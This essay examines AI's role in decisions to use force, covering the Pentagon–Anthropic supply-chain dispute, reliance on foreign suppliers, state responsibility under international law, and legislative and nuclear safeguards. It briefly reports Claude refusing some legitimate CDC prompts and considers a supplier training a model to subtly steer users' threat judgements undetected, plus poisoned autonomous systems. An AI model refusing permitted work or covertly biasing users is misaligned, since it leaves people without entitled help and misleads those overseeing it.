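In *Architectures of AI: Tech power broking war?* (2025), Miah Hammond-Errey, an Australian scholar of intelligence and technology, argues that a few companies control much of what AI depends on, including data, computing power and networks. She argues that this gives the companies and their leaders influence over whether states use force. If she is right, changing suppliers may achieve less than it seems to, because a government's new chatbot could run on computers rented from the same cloud company as the old one. But this concentration shows only that these companies could influence a decision about war, not that any of them has brought one about.

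Erskine and Miller describe how quickly the companies' policies have changed. In January 2024, OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses but kept its ban on developing or using weapons. That November, Anthropic joined Palantir and Amazon to offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies, and Meta offered its Llama models through partners even though its published policy still prohibited military use. In December, OpenAI partnered with the weapons company Anduril. In February 2025, Google removed its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. In June 2025, the US Army commissioned four Silicon Valley executives as lieutenant colonels.

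The companies presented these changes as a duty in a race with China. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, spoke of "our Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the making of the first atomic bombs. Erskine and Miller point out that this language is also profitable. OpenAI and Google have used it to lobby for the right to train their models on copyrighted material, and OpenAI claimed that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had such data and American companies did not. Erskine and Miller conclude that AI advice on going to war, and arguably war itself, has become part of the industry's business model.

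The evidence is stronger for the first half of that conclusion. A company that sells forecasts of war earns money when governments fear one, whether or not it happens. An actual war could ruin American AI companies, because they depend on chips made in Taiwan. They have a commercial interest in persuading governments to buy more AI and to see a rival as dangerous. That may make a later decision to use force more likely, even if no company wants a war. A company's warning may still be true even if the company profits from it.

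### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought openly over how much a supplier may demand. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. By January 2026 the terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

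In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January then required every Pentagon AI contract to allow any lawful use.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label usually meant for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin noted that the two threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

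Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. In early March he formally declared the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The day after he signed the declaration, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

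Anthropic challenged the two declarations in different courts, and the results conflicted:

| | California | Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law about sabotage by an adversary | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March | For the government, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government by 2–1, 25 September |
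| Main reason | The government had punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build restrictions into Claude |

The early rulings concerned whether to suspend the government's measures while the cases went on. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* contrasts Judge Lin's criticism of the Pentagon with the appeal judges' sympathy for it. The appeal judges thought financial harm to one company mattered less, with a war under way, than keeping judges out of the military's choice of AI suppliers.

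Both main rulings can stand because they concern separate declarations under different laws. The appeal judges held that a supplier's conduct can make it a risk under the 2018 law even if it has no bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions and no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. They also rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon had violated its free speech rights. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with their reading of the 2018 law. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she wrote that the law doesn't allow the government to blacklist a contractor for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

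Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). No decision was known as of 20 November.

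For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but other agencies may use it. Pentagon officials said in August that other models had replaced Claude in nearly all the military systems that once used it, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. However, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was still using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding software weaknesses. A former official said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

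### Could Anthropic have stopped a war?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. He told Amodei that Raytheon, which makes missiles, doesn't tell the military how to use them. Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, although Amodei had since told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

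Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and Amodei offered to help it move to another supplier. He objected to using Claude for autonomous warfare because he thought it was not yet reliable enough and a mistake might be disastrous. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws weren't written to address. The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore more about who sets the limits than about any planned operation.

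Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the military tests before using. The government eventually dropped its claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might corrupt a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect.

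The appeal judges nevertheless found the Pentagon's fear reasonable, because Anthropic trains Claude and could supply new versions, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. They also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version rejected some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. If a model refused an analyst's questions about a suspected chemical weapon, her report might have a gap the minister didn't know about.

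Anthropic could have slowed the Pentagon by withholding a new model, and in principle it could have trained the model to steer its users. Tests will usually reveal that a model refuses a task, but they are much less likely to reveal a slight tendency to rate one country as more threatening than another. Every supplier has this power, including those that allow any lawful use of their models, so the problem remained after Anthropic was removed.

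The closest thing to a veto was an arrangement that Michael said Anthropic had proposed in December 2025. The Pentagon would have had to phone the company for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits. During a missile attack, the missiles could land before the call ended. The arrangement would have covered only the two restricted uses, neither of which concerned whether the United States should go to war. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

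The United States went to war with Iran that spring. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in that war even after the talks had collapsed. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Michael said that Anthropic's terms banned battlefield management and weapons development. These restrictions are broader than the two that Judge Lin described as still in dispute in February.

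The government had far more power over Anthropic than the reverse. Anthropic told the court that the measures, if restored, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports the company's argument that American companies now risk punishment if they refuse Pentagon demands. A supplier that fears being blacklisted may also hesitate to tell the military that its model is unreliable for some task, which could leave leaders less well informed.

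### Relying on another country

A foreign customer has less power over a supplier than the Pentagon does, and may also depend on the supplier's government. In March 2025, days after Presidents Trump and Zelensky argued publicly in the White House, the United States stopped sending weapons to Ukraine and sharing intelligence with it. It also cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through a US government programme. The United States resumed the aid and intelligence sharing about a week later, when Ukraine accepted its proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Ukraine kept fighting throughout, so the pause did not take away its ability to use force. But losing the intelligence and images probably influenced its decision on the ceasefire. The loss of weapons was also a reason to agree.

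Ukraine's forces also rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In 2022 they sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but Starlink did not work there. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage, but later corrected this to say that it had never been on and that Musk had refused an urgent request to activate it. In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered coverage cut during a Ukrainian counter-offensive near Kherson in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Musk does acknowledge the Sevastopol refusal, in which a foreign businessman blocked one attack in a war that was already under way.

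Cloud companies can do something similar. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The newspaper also reported that the unit had quickly moved its data elsewhere. The cutoff slowed the unit down but did not end the surveillance.

AI models themselves became subject to such controls in June 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the American government barred foreign citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos model, even engineers who had helped develop it, and lifted the ban two weeks later without a public explanation. The ban showed allies that Washington could withdraw an American model without warning, though nothing suggests that it affected any country's decision about war. David Sacks, who ran Trump's AI policy until early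 2026, had wanted the world to depend on American AI technology.

Allies can influence a government's decision by controlling what it sees. Before the invasion of Iraq, Germany's intelligence service controlled access to the Iraqi defector known as Curveball, and American officials had almost no chance to question him. The German government opposed the war and had no wish to push the United States into it, but its control of the source made his claims harder to check. An AI system that sends allies a threat score without the underlying data would put them in the same position as those American officials. NATO commanders who use Maven depend on an American company's software, but they can check its output more easily if they can also see the sensor data.

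### Is this kind of dependence new?

States have relied on outsiders for as long as they have bought weapons and made alliances. Sometimes an ally could stop an attack before it began. In late August 2013 France was preparing to join American air strikes on Syria. When President Obama decided to ask Congress first, President Hollande called off the French strikes because he was unwilling to act alone. In other cases an ally could only make an attack harder. When the United States bombed Libya in 1986, France and Spain refused to let its aircraft cross their territory, so the bombers flew from Britain around the coast of Europe to attack. Neither case involved AI, and France's dependence in 2013 was greater than any known dependence on a language model.

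AI makes some of this influence harder to notice. Hollande knew why he couldn't count on American support, but a minister may never learn that a supplier's update changed how her analysts' model describes a neighbouring country. One company can also advise many governments, so a flaw in its model may alarm several of them at once. They might then mistake their agreement for confirmation, just as a prime minister might when two of her agencies use the same system.

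A government can also force companies to cooperate, within limits. During the Korean War, President Truman seized America's steel mills to prevent a strike from stopping production, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no authority to do so. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so the courts have not decided whether the Act could force a company to supply a model on the government's terms. Compulsion also works better for steel than for advice, because officials can count tonnes of steel but can't easily tell whether reluctant engineers have done their best work. A government can rarely compel a company in another country, as Ukraine found with SpaceX.

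Using several suppliers is often a better remedy. Michael said in May that the Pentagon had relied too much on one AI company. The defence contractor Lockheed expected little disruption from the ban on Anthropic because no part of its work depended on a single language model. The Pentagon replaced Claude in most systems within months, but the NSA kept Mythos, which suggests that substitutes were easy to find for ordinary tasks but much harder to find for the most advanced ones.

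Suppose the prime minister needs four outside services in a crisis: satellite images, a communications network, a cloud and a language model. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable, independently of the others, all four will work about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). With a second, independent supplier for each service, the figure rises to about 99 per cent:

(1 − 0.05²)⁴ ≈ 0.99

Most of this benefit depends on the suppliers being independent of one another. If all eight companies are American and there is a 4 per cent chance that the US government orders them to stop, adding more American suppliers cannot raise the figure above 96 per cent. The prime minister would need suppliers in different countries, or her own system.

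Some governments are trying to build national systems. France's defence ministry has signed an agreement with Mistral, a French AI company, but Mistral relies on chips designed by the American company Nvidia and made in Taiwan. A foreign government that blocked the supply of chips could delay the next French models, but could not switch off those already in use. Downloading an open model, which a state can run and modify on its own computers, is cheaper. Nobody can withdraw the copy, but the state also gets whatever behaviour the developers trained into it, and many open models come from Chinese companies.

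National and downloaded models may also be less capable than the newest American ones. This would be a serious disadvantage in cyber defence, where a better model may find a weakness sooner. It matters less for judging whether a neighbour will invade, because no model has a long record of correct predictions. A prime minister might reasonably prefer an older model that her own staff have tested for years to a newer one that a foreign company replaces every few months. But a single national company could become so important that ministers would be afraid to question its work. Its engineers would still choose the data and the defaults, though they would be subject to the country's own laws.

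### Should a company be able to refuse?

The Pentagon's supporters see a refusal like Anthropic's as a threat to democracy. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. The institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if the supplier means no harm. In a post quoted by MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Department of War, "not a tech company".

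This argument has force. Nobody elected Amodei or Musk, and voters cannot remove them. A company could refuse to support even a lawful war of self-defence because its staff disliked the war or because it had factories in the attacking country.

But Anthropic's refusal left the government free to do anything lawful with another company's model. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, as long as it did not punish Anthropic for its views. Democratic control also involves Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war and can pass laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Because Anthropic did not quietly agree, legislators and voters learned that the Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use, and that the company thought its model unfit for some of them.

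A company's refusal, however, only weakly restrains the state. Google's withdrawal did not end Project Maven, and other models soon replaced Claude. OpenAI and Google also relaxed their rules within a few years of publishing them. A company can change its policy whenever its board agrees, so citizens who want such limits to last will need their legislature to adopt them.

Musk's refusal over Sevastopol is harder to defend than Anthropic's. Isaacson reports that Musk feared the attack would provoke a nuclear response. He may have been right to worry, though Ukraine later damaged the Russian fleet repeatedly without provoking one. But Musk made the choice during the operation, and Ukraine's elected government learned of it too late to find another way to guide its drones. If SpaceX had told Ukraine beforehand where Starlink would not work, Ukrainian commanders could have changed the plan or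 asked an ally for help.

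## Who is responsible when AI contributes to a wrongful war?

If a prime minister bombs a neighbour because a foreign company's forecast wrongly predicted an invasion, her state is responsible for the attack. Her government may be able to sue the company, but under international law the neighbour's claim is against her state.

### Whose act was it?

The main rules are the Articles on State Responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission finished in 2001. They aren't a treaty, but governments and courts generally accept them as a statement of customary law, the unwritten rules that states treat as binding. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Anything its armed forces or intelligence agencies do is automatically attributable to it, even if they exceed their authority. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition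 on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) applies this rule to an agency that deploys an AI system.

Conduct involving AI software can still be attributed to a state, because it is the conduct of the people who put the software to use. In Deeks's scenarios, State A's navy leaves armed underwater vehicles at sea with permission to fire, and that decision is State A's act. State A can't disown the vehicles' misjudgement of a passing warship, just as it couldn't disown a missile with a faulty fuse. The same is true if State A hires a contractor to run the vehicles and either gives it military powers or directs its work. Attribution is harder when a state gives software to volunteer hackers or an armed group and then has little to do with how they use it.

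Leaders personally face much less legal risk. The International Criminal Court can try them for the crime of aggression, but it can try nationals of non-member states, such as the United States, China and Russia, for that crime only if the Security Council refers the case. The accused must also have known the facts that made the attack unlawful. A president who believed a false warning of invasion might therefore escape conviction even though his state had broken the UN Charter.

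### Can an honest mistake excuse an attack?

Attributing an act to a state does not establish that the act was unlawful. In January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran said they had mistaken it for an incoming missile. *The Downing of Flight PS752* (RMLNLU Law Review, 2021) examines whether an attack based on such a mistake of fact can fall within the right of self-defence.

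If an honest mistake is enough to excuse a state, Iran has an excuse as long as its account is true. If the mistake must also be reasonable, its excuse is weak, because its own investigators found that the crew had misaligned their radar and fired without reaching their command centre. If no mistake can excuse a state, the cause of the error doesn't matter.

The text of the Charter favours the strictest rule, since Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", not if a state believes that one has. The case that followed the mining of the *Samuel B. Roberts* also favours it. In 2003 the International Court of Justice found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine highly suggestive but not conclusive, and held that the United States had not justified its attacks on the oil platforms as self-defence. Iran still got no compensation, for reasons to do with a trade treaty. The judges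 also described the requirement of necessity as strict and objective. *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, a guide from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, cites this passage and warns that mistakes and even involuntary acts may be unlawful uses of force.

States have sometimes been more forgiving in practice. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible if it used force because it mistakenly believed it was under armed attack. Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Argentina and Brazil seemed to agree. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without accepting legal responsibility.

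The law professor Marko Milanovic has tentatively suggested a compromise that would excuse an honest and objectively reasonable mistake, but only in an on-the-spot reaction that meets Webster's formula and leaves "no moment for deliberation". This could protect a captain whose guns fire at what looks like a missile five seconds away, but hardly a prime minister who spent a week reading forecasts before she ordered a first strike. Deeks is more generous and presumes the same excuse would be available to a state that relied reasonably on a decision-support system. Milanovic's limit seems safer, because a government with time to check a forecast has less need of an excuse for not checking it. The excuse is a little awkward even for automated systems, since the state has no time to deliberate partly because it chose to automate.

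Buchan asks an earlier question, whether a state can break the ban on force without meaning to. Most specialists think the state must have intended to use force, usually against the state it hit. Buchan thinks neither intention nor negligence is necessary. He points out that China condemned the bombing of its Belgrade embassy "whether deliberate or not", and that recent government statements on cyber operations don't require intention. Australia and New Zealand, for example, count effects that are "intended or reasonably expected".

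He bases responsibility on causation rather than fault. The harm must be one that would not have happened without the state's conduct and that a reasonable state would have foreseen when launching the operation. A state that took every sensible precaution would still be responsible for foreseeable harm, but not for a freak accident.

Buchan's evidence gives his conclusion only weak support. China did not name the ban on force in its protest, and a government that leaves fault out of a statement may not have thought about it. His practical argument is better. The opacity of AI can make it impossible to establish what a state intended or knew, as International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) also notes, so a rule based on intention would be hardest to enforce against the states that rely most on AI. But even if Buchan is right, a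 state that has used force can still plead self-defence, which reopens the dispute about mistakes.

### What counts as reasonable care?

Deeks concludes, tentatively because there is so little practice, that a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. Before deploying a system that can start a fight, such a state would train it on enough good data and test it both in development and in realistic conditions. It would also make sure the system used force only when necessary and proportionately, and review whether the weapon could comply with the laws of war.

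She would also require very high confidence in the system's performance, attempts by friendly hackers to break into it, and trials against an opposing AI system. If other governments say that this goes beyond reasonable care, she would have them adopt a stricter standard, an "abundance of caution", for decisions to use force.

The choice of standard changes the result in some of her scenarios:

| Scenario | Reasonable care, without the extra checks | Abundance of caution |
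|---|---|---|
| Flawed system: State A's vehicles sink State B's warships | No breach if State A can prove that it took reasonable care | Probably a breach, because tougher tests should have exposed the fault |
| Poisoned before testing: State A's vehicles hit State C | Probably a breach, if reasonable security and tests would have exposed the poisoning | Probably a breach |
| Hacked after testing: State A's vehicles hit State C | Disputed | Probably a breach, unless State A had very strong security and could not have foreseen so skilled an attack |
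| Competitive systems: State B's vehicles sink State A's | Probably unreasonable on both sides | A clearer failure by both |

The case of the hacked system is disputed because State A could plead *force majeure*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control that makes it impossible to obey the law. A state loses this defence if it helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk. Deeks thinks that a clash between uncrewed vehicles might have qualified in 2015, when such encounters were rare, but that states should now expect them.

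State B's poisoning was at least an unlawful intervention in State A's affairs. If State B could foresee that the vehicles would fire missiles, there is also a good argument that it caused an unlawful use of force against State C. Buchan's test supports this argument, because the vehicles would not have fired without State B's interference.

Suppose that State A has 20 vehicles, that each assesses ten passing ships a day, and that every assessment carries one chance in 100,000 of a wrongful launch. The fleet makes 73,000 assessments a year, so the chance of at least one wrongful launch in that year is

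1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁷³'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.52

These invented figures show why even a low error rate may be too high. They also show a problem with Buchan's test. State A's engineers could foresee that a wrongful launch was likely, but not which ship the vehicles would sink. If the test requires only that general prediction, almost any wrongful attack by a large autonomous fleet is foreseeable.

State A would need an error rate of about one in 7.3 million to bring the annual risk below 1 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the system met that rate, its testers would have to run nearly 22 million independent trials without an error. They could run that many only in simulation, and State A would still have to show that the simulated ships behaved like real ones.

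A state should continue to take reasonable care after it deploys a system. If State A's flawed system sinks State B's warships, a reasonable State A would switch off the remaining vehicles and test them again. Deeks would make State A prove that its error was reasonable, which is fair because State A has the test records. State A might owe compensation even if it proves this, though lawyers disagree.

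### Can a forecast prove that force is necessary?

A decision-support system raises a different problem because its output becomes part of a legal argument. In *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, Roscini (2026) accepts that AI may help identify incoming threats, but thinks that necessity and proportionality are hard to write into code because they depend so much on context.

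Roscini argues that if a state may ever act before an attack begins, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else. An attack that is only possible gives no right to strike first. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius drew a similar line in 1625, when he allowed war in defence of life against an immediate and certain danger but not a "merely assumed" one.

The prime minister can learn neither of these things from the forecast of a 90 per cent chance of invasion. The forecast doesn't include a date, and if the attack is four months away, she has four months for diplomacy. An early warning can therefore weaken the legal case for a strike while strengthening the military case. Governments that accept the looser test of a last feasible window would give the forecast more weight, but they would still need to know when the window closes.

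The figure also does not show that force is necessary. It may be the chance of invasion if her government does nothing, and a call to the neighbour's president or a visible reinforcement of the border might reduce that chance to 20 per cent. To defend a strike, she would have to explain why such alternatives would fail. She would also need to know what kind of attack she was preventing, because bombing an entire air force requires a very different justification from destroying one missile battery. An opaque forecast might correctly predict the invasion without giving her any of this information.

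The forecast would be much more useful as a reason to investigate. If it prompts analysts to examine a depot and they find fuel, ammunition and an intercepted order to advance, the government can rely on that evidence and leave the forecast out of its case for war. It then doesn't need to explain how a neural network produced the forecast, as it would if the forecast were its main reason for going to war.

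### A war without reasons

The UN Charter requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report this immediately to the Security Council, and ministers must also answer to their legislature and the public. Deeks and colleagues point out that a government may be unable to give them its real reasons if it relied on an opaque forecast.

The prime minister's staff could ask a language model to write a justification afterwards. It might be fluent and legally sound, but it would not be evidence of why she ordered the strike. Governments invented justifications before AI too, and investigators could sometimes expose them by comparing the public case with private papers.

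The Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war made that comparison using more than 150,000 documents and testimony from more than 150 witnesses. One of the documents was a July 2002 note in which Prime Minister Tony Blair told President Bush, "I will be with you, whatever." The inquiry could compare that promise with what Blair's government was saying in public at the time, eight months before the invasion.

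The Iraq Inquiry could also use the papers to trace a single piece of bad intelligence. In September 2002, MI6 circulated reports from a new source who described Iraqi chemical agents in glass containers. Someone pointed out that real chemical munitions didn't normally use glass, but the action film *The Rock* had shown nerve gas in glass spheres. Doubts about the source grew that winter, but MI6 did not formally withdraw the reports until July 2003, after the invasion. A language model trained on film plots could make the same mistake. Investigators could not find out where it got the idea by asking it, because any answer would be newly generated text rather than a memory.

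Records of human decisions also have gaps. The legal case for the Iraq war depended on Iraq having committed further serious breaches of its UN obligations. In March 2003 the attorney general's office asked Blair to confirm that it had, and Blair's office replied the next day that this was his unequivocal view. The Iraq Inquiry could not establish exactly what he based that view on. It could still identify who had asked the question, who had answered and when, and could criticise the process as "far from satisfactory", although it did not rule on whether the war was legal.

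An inquiry into an AI-assisted war could reconstruct some of what went wrong if the agencies had kept the model and the prompts. Khachatryan, writing about the conduct of war, calls for tamper-resistant records of every input and decision so that people can reconstruct failures. Even complete records might show only that the model gave a probability of 90 per cent, the analyst trusted the model and the prime minister trusted the analyst. The inquiry could still use them to identify where somebody should have asked for more evidence.

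### The double black box

No one can study the records until a government releases them. Deeks's 2025 book *The Double Black Box* takes its title from the combination of secret government and opaque AI. Outsiders can't see what the security agencies are doing, and the agencies can't fully understand how their own systems reach their results.

Government secrecy and the opacity of AI models make each other harder to overcome. A member of an intelligence committee may be allowed to read the secret file but lack the time and training to judge the model behind it. University researchers who could test the model aren't allowed access to it. The supplier may also withhold its training data as a trade secret. When senators demanded an investigation into the Chinese ship incident, they had to cite press reports.

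Agencies need to keep some details of a warning system secret so that an enemy can't evade it, but this doesn't justify hiding the system's false-alarm rate from the legislators who fund it.

### Two proposals for filling the gap

Sarah Logan, an international relations scholar, suggests borrowing evidence rules from international criminal law when records of an AI-assisted decision are missing. Criminal courts have long dealt with missing records, because people who commit atrocities rarely keep complete ones. Judges at the International Criminal Court can admit many kinds of evidence, weighing how much each item proves against any unfairness to the accused. They may also infer a missing fact from the circumstances if it is the only reasonable conclusion.

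Under similar rules, an inquiry could treat a surviving AI forecast like a document by an unknown author. To help find out what happened, it could trace who handled the forecast, compare it with satellite images from the same day, and hear experts on how the version of the model that produced it usually behaved.

A rule of evidence would help much less in establishing why the government thought force was necessary. If ministers had only an AI system's unexplained estimate of 90 per cent, no rule could supply a reason that nobody had at the time. An inquiry that constructed a good case for war years later might even excuse a government that had acted without one.

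The requirement that the evidence allow only one reasonable conclusion also protects the accused. That protection is right when a person may go to prison, but it is too generous to a state that has lost its own files. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice allowed a victim state to rely more freely on inference when another state controlled the evidence. Applying that approach to missing model records would give agencies a reason to keep such records.

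The political scientist Mitja Sienknecht points out that many people build, buy, adapt and use an AI system, and the system itself can't bear responsibility, so there may be nobody to answer for a bad outcome. Sienknecht would assign "proxy responsibility" to an oversight body that answers for the system. If a forecast turned out to rest on poisoned data, legislators would know whom to summon, and the body's members, expecting this, would have a strong reason to ask about the data beforehand.

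But the body would not have built the system or ordered the war. Its members would be scapegoats if they had no power to stop a system's use. If they did have that power, the prime minister might use their approval as an excuse and say that the experts had certified the forecast. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will shift responsibility onto machines, and shifting it onto a committee would be more convincing. The proposal is defensible only if the body answers for a limited question, such as whether the system was fit to forecast invasions, and the prime minister still answers for the war. The state's liability to the country it attacked would be the same in either case.

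### What legislatures can demand

A legislature can ask for the reasons for a war while it can still refuse to approve it. The US Congress has the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without asking it. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and to report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. The report must explain the circumstances that made sending them necessary, the legal authority, and the expected scope and duration. Without approval from Congress, the president must normally end the operation after 60 days, with up to 30 more for a safe withdrawal.

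The government could use the report to disclose that a forecast influenced its decision, but the report comes after the fighting has begun and may be secret. After an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, the Trump administration classified its entire report.

The word "hostilities" is another weakness in the law. In 2011 the Obama administration continued bombing Libya past the 60-day limit, arguing that the campaign did not count as hostilities under the law, partly because American forces faced little danger. A president who sent only uncrewed vessels could make the same argument more easily.

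Under a 2005 law, the German government must get approval from the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before it sends troops on an armed mission abroad. The request must state the mission's task, area, legal basis, maximum number of troops, capabilities, duration and cost. Members can accept or reject it but can't amend it, and they can later withdraw their consent. If danger is imminent, the government may act first, but it must seek approval at once and end the mission if the Bundestag refuses.

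How well legislators can judge a proposed war depends on the information they have. On 18 March 2003, the British House of Commons backed the invasion of Iraq by 412 votes to 149. Members had a short statement from the attorney general that war would be lawful, but they had not seen his longer advice of 7 March, which set out the arguments on both sides.

Legislators facing an AI-assisted case for war could ask the government to add a few things to a German-style request:

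- the evidence for an attack that doesn't depend on the forecast
- the system's past false alarms and missed attacks
- which of the agencies that agree used the same model or data
- the objections of analysts who disagreed
- a promise to preserve the model, data and prompts for a later inquiry.

Some answers would have to be given behind closed doors to a committee with its own technical staff. None of this works for a system that responds to an attack in seconds, so legislators would have to examine the rule for automated self-defence before the navy put the vehicles to sea, and again whenever engineers changed the software or connected it to another weapon.

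## Which rules and safeguards keep the decision in human hands?

Legislators have few rules against which to assess an automated defence before it goes to sea. Governments have made their clearest promises about nuclear weapons, but even those promises leave many questions unanswered.

### What the nuclear pledges cover

In a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, Britain and the United States promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warnings and analysis. The promise still allows AI to do that work, because an officer reading a machine's warning and passing it on counts as human involvement.

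In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The statement does not cover the use of AI in warning or analysis, and the two governments announced no way to verify that either was complying.

American law is narrower still. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy has no penalty attached. A White House framework of October 2024 went further and banned any use of AI that removed the human in the loop from actions critical to informing or carrying out such a decision, but a later president can rewrite it. None of these texts requires more than one person to agree, and an American president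 can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. France, Britain, the United States and Russia voted against it. One reason may be that it covers whole systems that these states keep secret, so their votes don't show that they want machines to launch missiles. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's next review conference ended in May 2026 without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*.

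### How automatic is Perimeter?

Russia is not known to have made a similar pledge, and it inherited Perimeter from the Soviet Union. Western writers often describe Perimeter as a doomsday machine that would launch by itself. The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed people who had worked on it for his book *The Dead Hand* (2009), describes something less automatic. Soviet designers considered a version with no people in it, but the country did not build one. The system that entered service in 1985 was meant to work in five steps:

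1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for the light, radiation and ground shocks of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks whether its links to the military's General Staff still work.
4. If it has detected explosions and the links are dead, a few duty officers in a deep bunker receive the authority to launch.
5. The officers fire special rockets that fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

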